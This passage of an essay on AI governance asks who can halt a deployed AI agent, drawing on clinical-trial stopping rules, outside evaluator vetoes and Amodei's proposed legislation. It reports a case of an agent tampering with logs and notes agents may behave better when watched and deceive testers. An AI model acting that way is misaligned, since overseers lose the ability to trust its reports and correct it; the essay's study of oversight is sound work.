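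An internal auditor has no veto. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the auditor makes it more likely that the board knows enough to use the formal authority it already has. At Lena's company, an auditor might have asked six months earlier who could shut down an agent if the chief technology officer was on a plane. Answering that routine question would have saved ten days. An audit would have helped much less on the Monday, because auditors review how a company makes decisions and should not make those decisions themselves.

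### How a clinical trial stops

In medicine, some outside evaluators work much closer to the decision. Many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the drug's maker. The committee reviews the results during the trial, when the company and the treating doctors can't see which group is doing better. If the drug is causing harm, the committee recommends stopping the trial.

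The committee agrees its stopping rules before the results come in. This is partly to prevent wishful thinking and partly a matter of statistics. If a committee checks the data five times, and each time uses a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. One popular solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, demands very strong evidence at first and less later. With five looks, the committee stops at look *k* if the difference between the groups exceeds

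2.04 × √(5/*k*)

standard errors. That is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

In December 2006 the committee for a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug that Pfizer had great hopes for, reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. The groups were about the same size, so if the drug had no effect, each death was equally likely to fall in either. The gap is then

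(82 − 51) / √(82 + 51) ≈ 2.7

standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Pfizer had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the drug, and it ended the trial and the whole programme that weekend.

A developer could write a similar rule for an agent. Suppose Lena's company had agreed in advance to switch off any agent if the 95% Wilson interval for its rate of log-tampering lay entirely above 1%. Her first result, 6 edits in 200 runs, gives an interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the company would have switched the agent off on Monday evening. The officer could still have asked for his larger sample while it was off.

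Testing an AI agent differs from a drug trial in three ways. An agent, unlike a drug, may behave better if it suspects it is being watched. A drug trial also has a comparison group and an undisputed outcome, whereas two testers may disagree about whether an agent has deceived anyone. Finally, a drug trial ends, while testing of an agent may continue indefinitely. If a company tested a harmless agent every night for a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each night, it would get about 18 false alarms. It would therefore need a stricter rule, or halts that disrupted little enough for it to tolerate mistakes.

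The most important difference is who enforces the advice. A data monitoring committee usually only recommends, and the drug company formally decides, much as Altman does with his Safety Advisory Group. The committee still has a lot of real authority because, if the company ignores it, regulators can suspend the trial, ethics boards can withdraw their approval, and doctors can stop enrolling patients. An AI developer that ignored the same advice about a training run would face no regulator with the power to suspend it.

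### Should an outsider have a veto?

The argument for giving someone outside the company a veto is mostly about incentives. The people who now decide own large stakes in the company, compete with rivals who may be a few months behind, and have often tied their reputations to the model. Even if they are honest, they may need more convincing than they should. METR's review of the February report shows that an outsider can read the same evidence and judge it inadequate. At present, such a reviewer can publish its findings but can't force a halt.

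A formal veto may have little effect in practice, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require developers to let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so a model could be released without a completed evaluation because the agency was busy or underfunded. Requiring developers to wait for the results would fix that, but a slow agency could then delay every harmless release, and companies would have good reason to complain.

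Some objections to an evaluator's veto are stronger than delay. The evaluator would probably become too cautious, because it would be blamed for approving a dangerous model, while hardly anyone would notice the benefits lost if it blocked a safe one. Few organisations are competent to do the job, and most of those have worked closely with the companies. METR has its current access partly because it has no power, and company staff might stop talking freely to it if anything they said could shut down their project.

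These objections are strongest against a permanent veto over releases. They are much weaker against a power to suspend one model's internal use for, say, two weeks, unless the board extended the suspension. An evaluator that misused this power would waste some engineers' time and have to explain itself to the directors. The same power could have stopped Lena's agent on the first day. It would also require the directors to make a decision, which the current rules mostly let them avoid. A company could grant this power now, without waiting for a law, so it is a little surprising that none has announced it.

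### Amodei's proposal to block training by law

Amodei wants the law to go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's accompanying framework would require each developer to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an authority to block risky models and a system for rating and assigning evaluators, which would keep companies from choosing the most lenient.

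His November essay outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The pacing measures would stop developers from training or deploying a model above a certain capability level unless their safety and security had improved to match, according to the Associated Press. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would do the mandatory testing.

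This would be a large change, because the law could then stop a training run. It would also remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, since careless rivals would have to stop too, at least within one country. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation, and by November it was doing so. A rival might fairly reply that a leading company has a lot to gain from a legal limit on the pace of development, though the limit would bind Anthropic as well.

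The proposal still considers a model's capability first. If a model crossed a threshold, evidence that it deceived its testers could show that safety had not kept up, and the law could then block the model. A less capable model that deceived people would not be covered unless the testing rules caught it some other way. The published outline also does not say who would judge whether safety had improved enough, which is where most disputes in companies' own frameworks arise.

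Congress may not have to settle such details for a long time. Trump disagreed with Amodei's September call to slow down, and weeks later he signed an accord that leaves the companies to police themselves.
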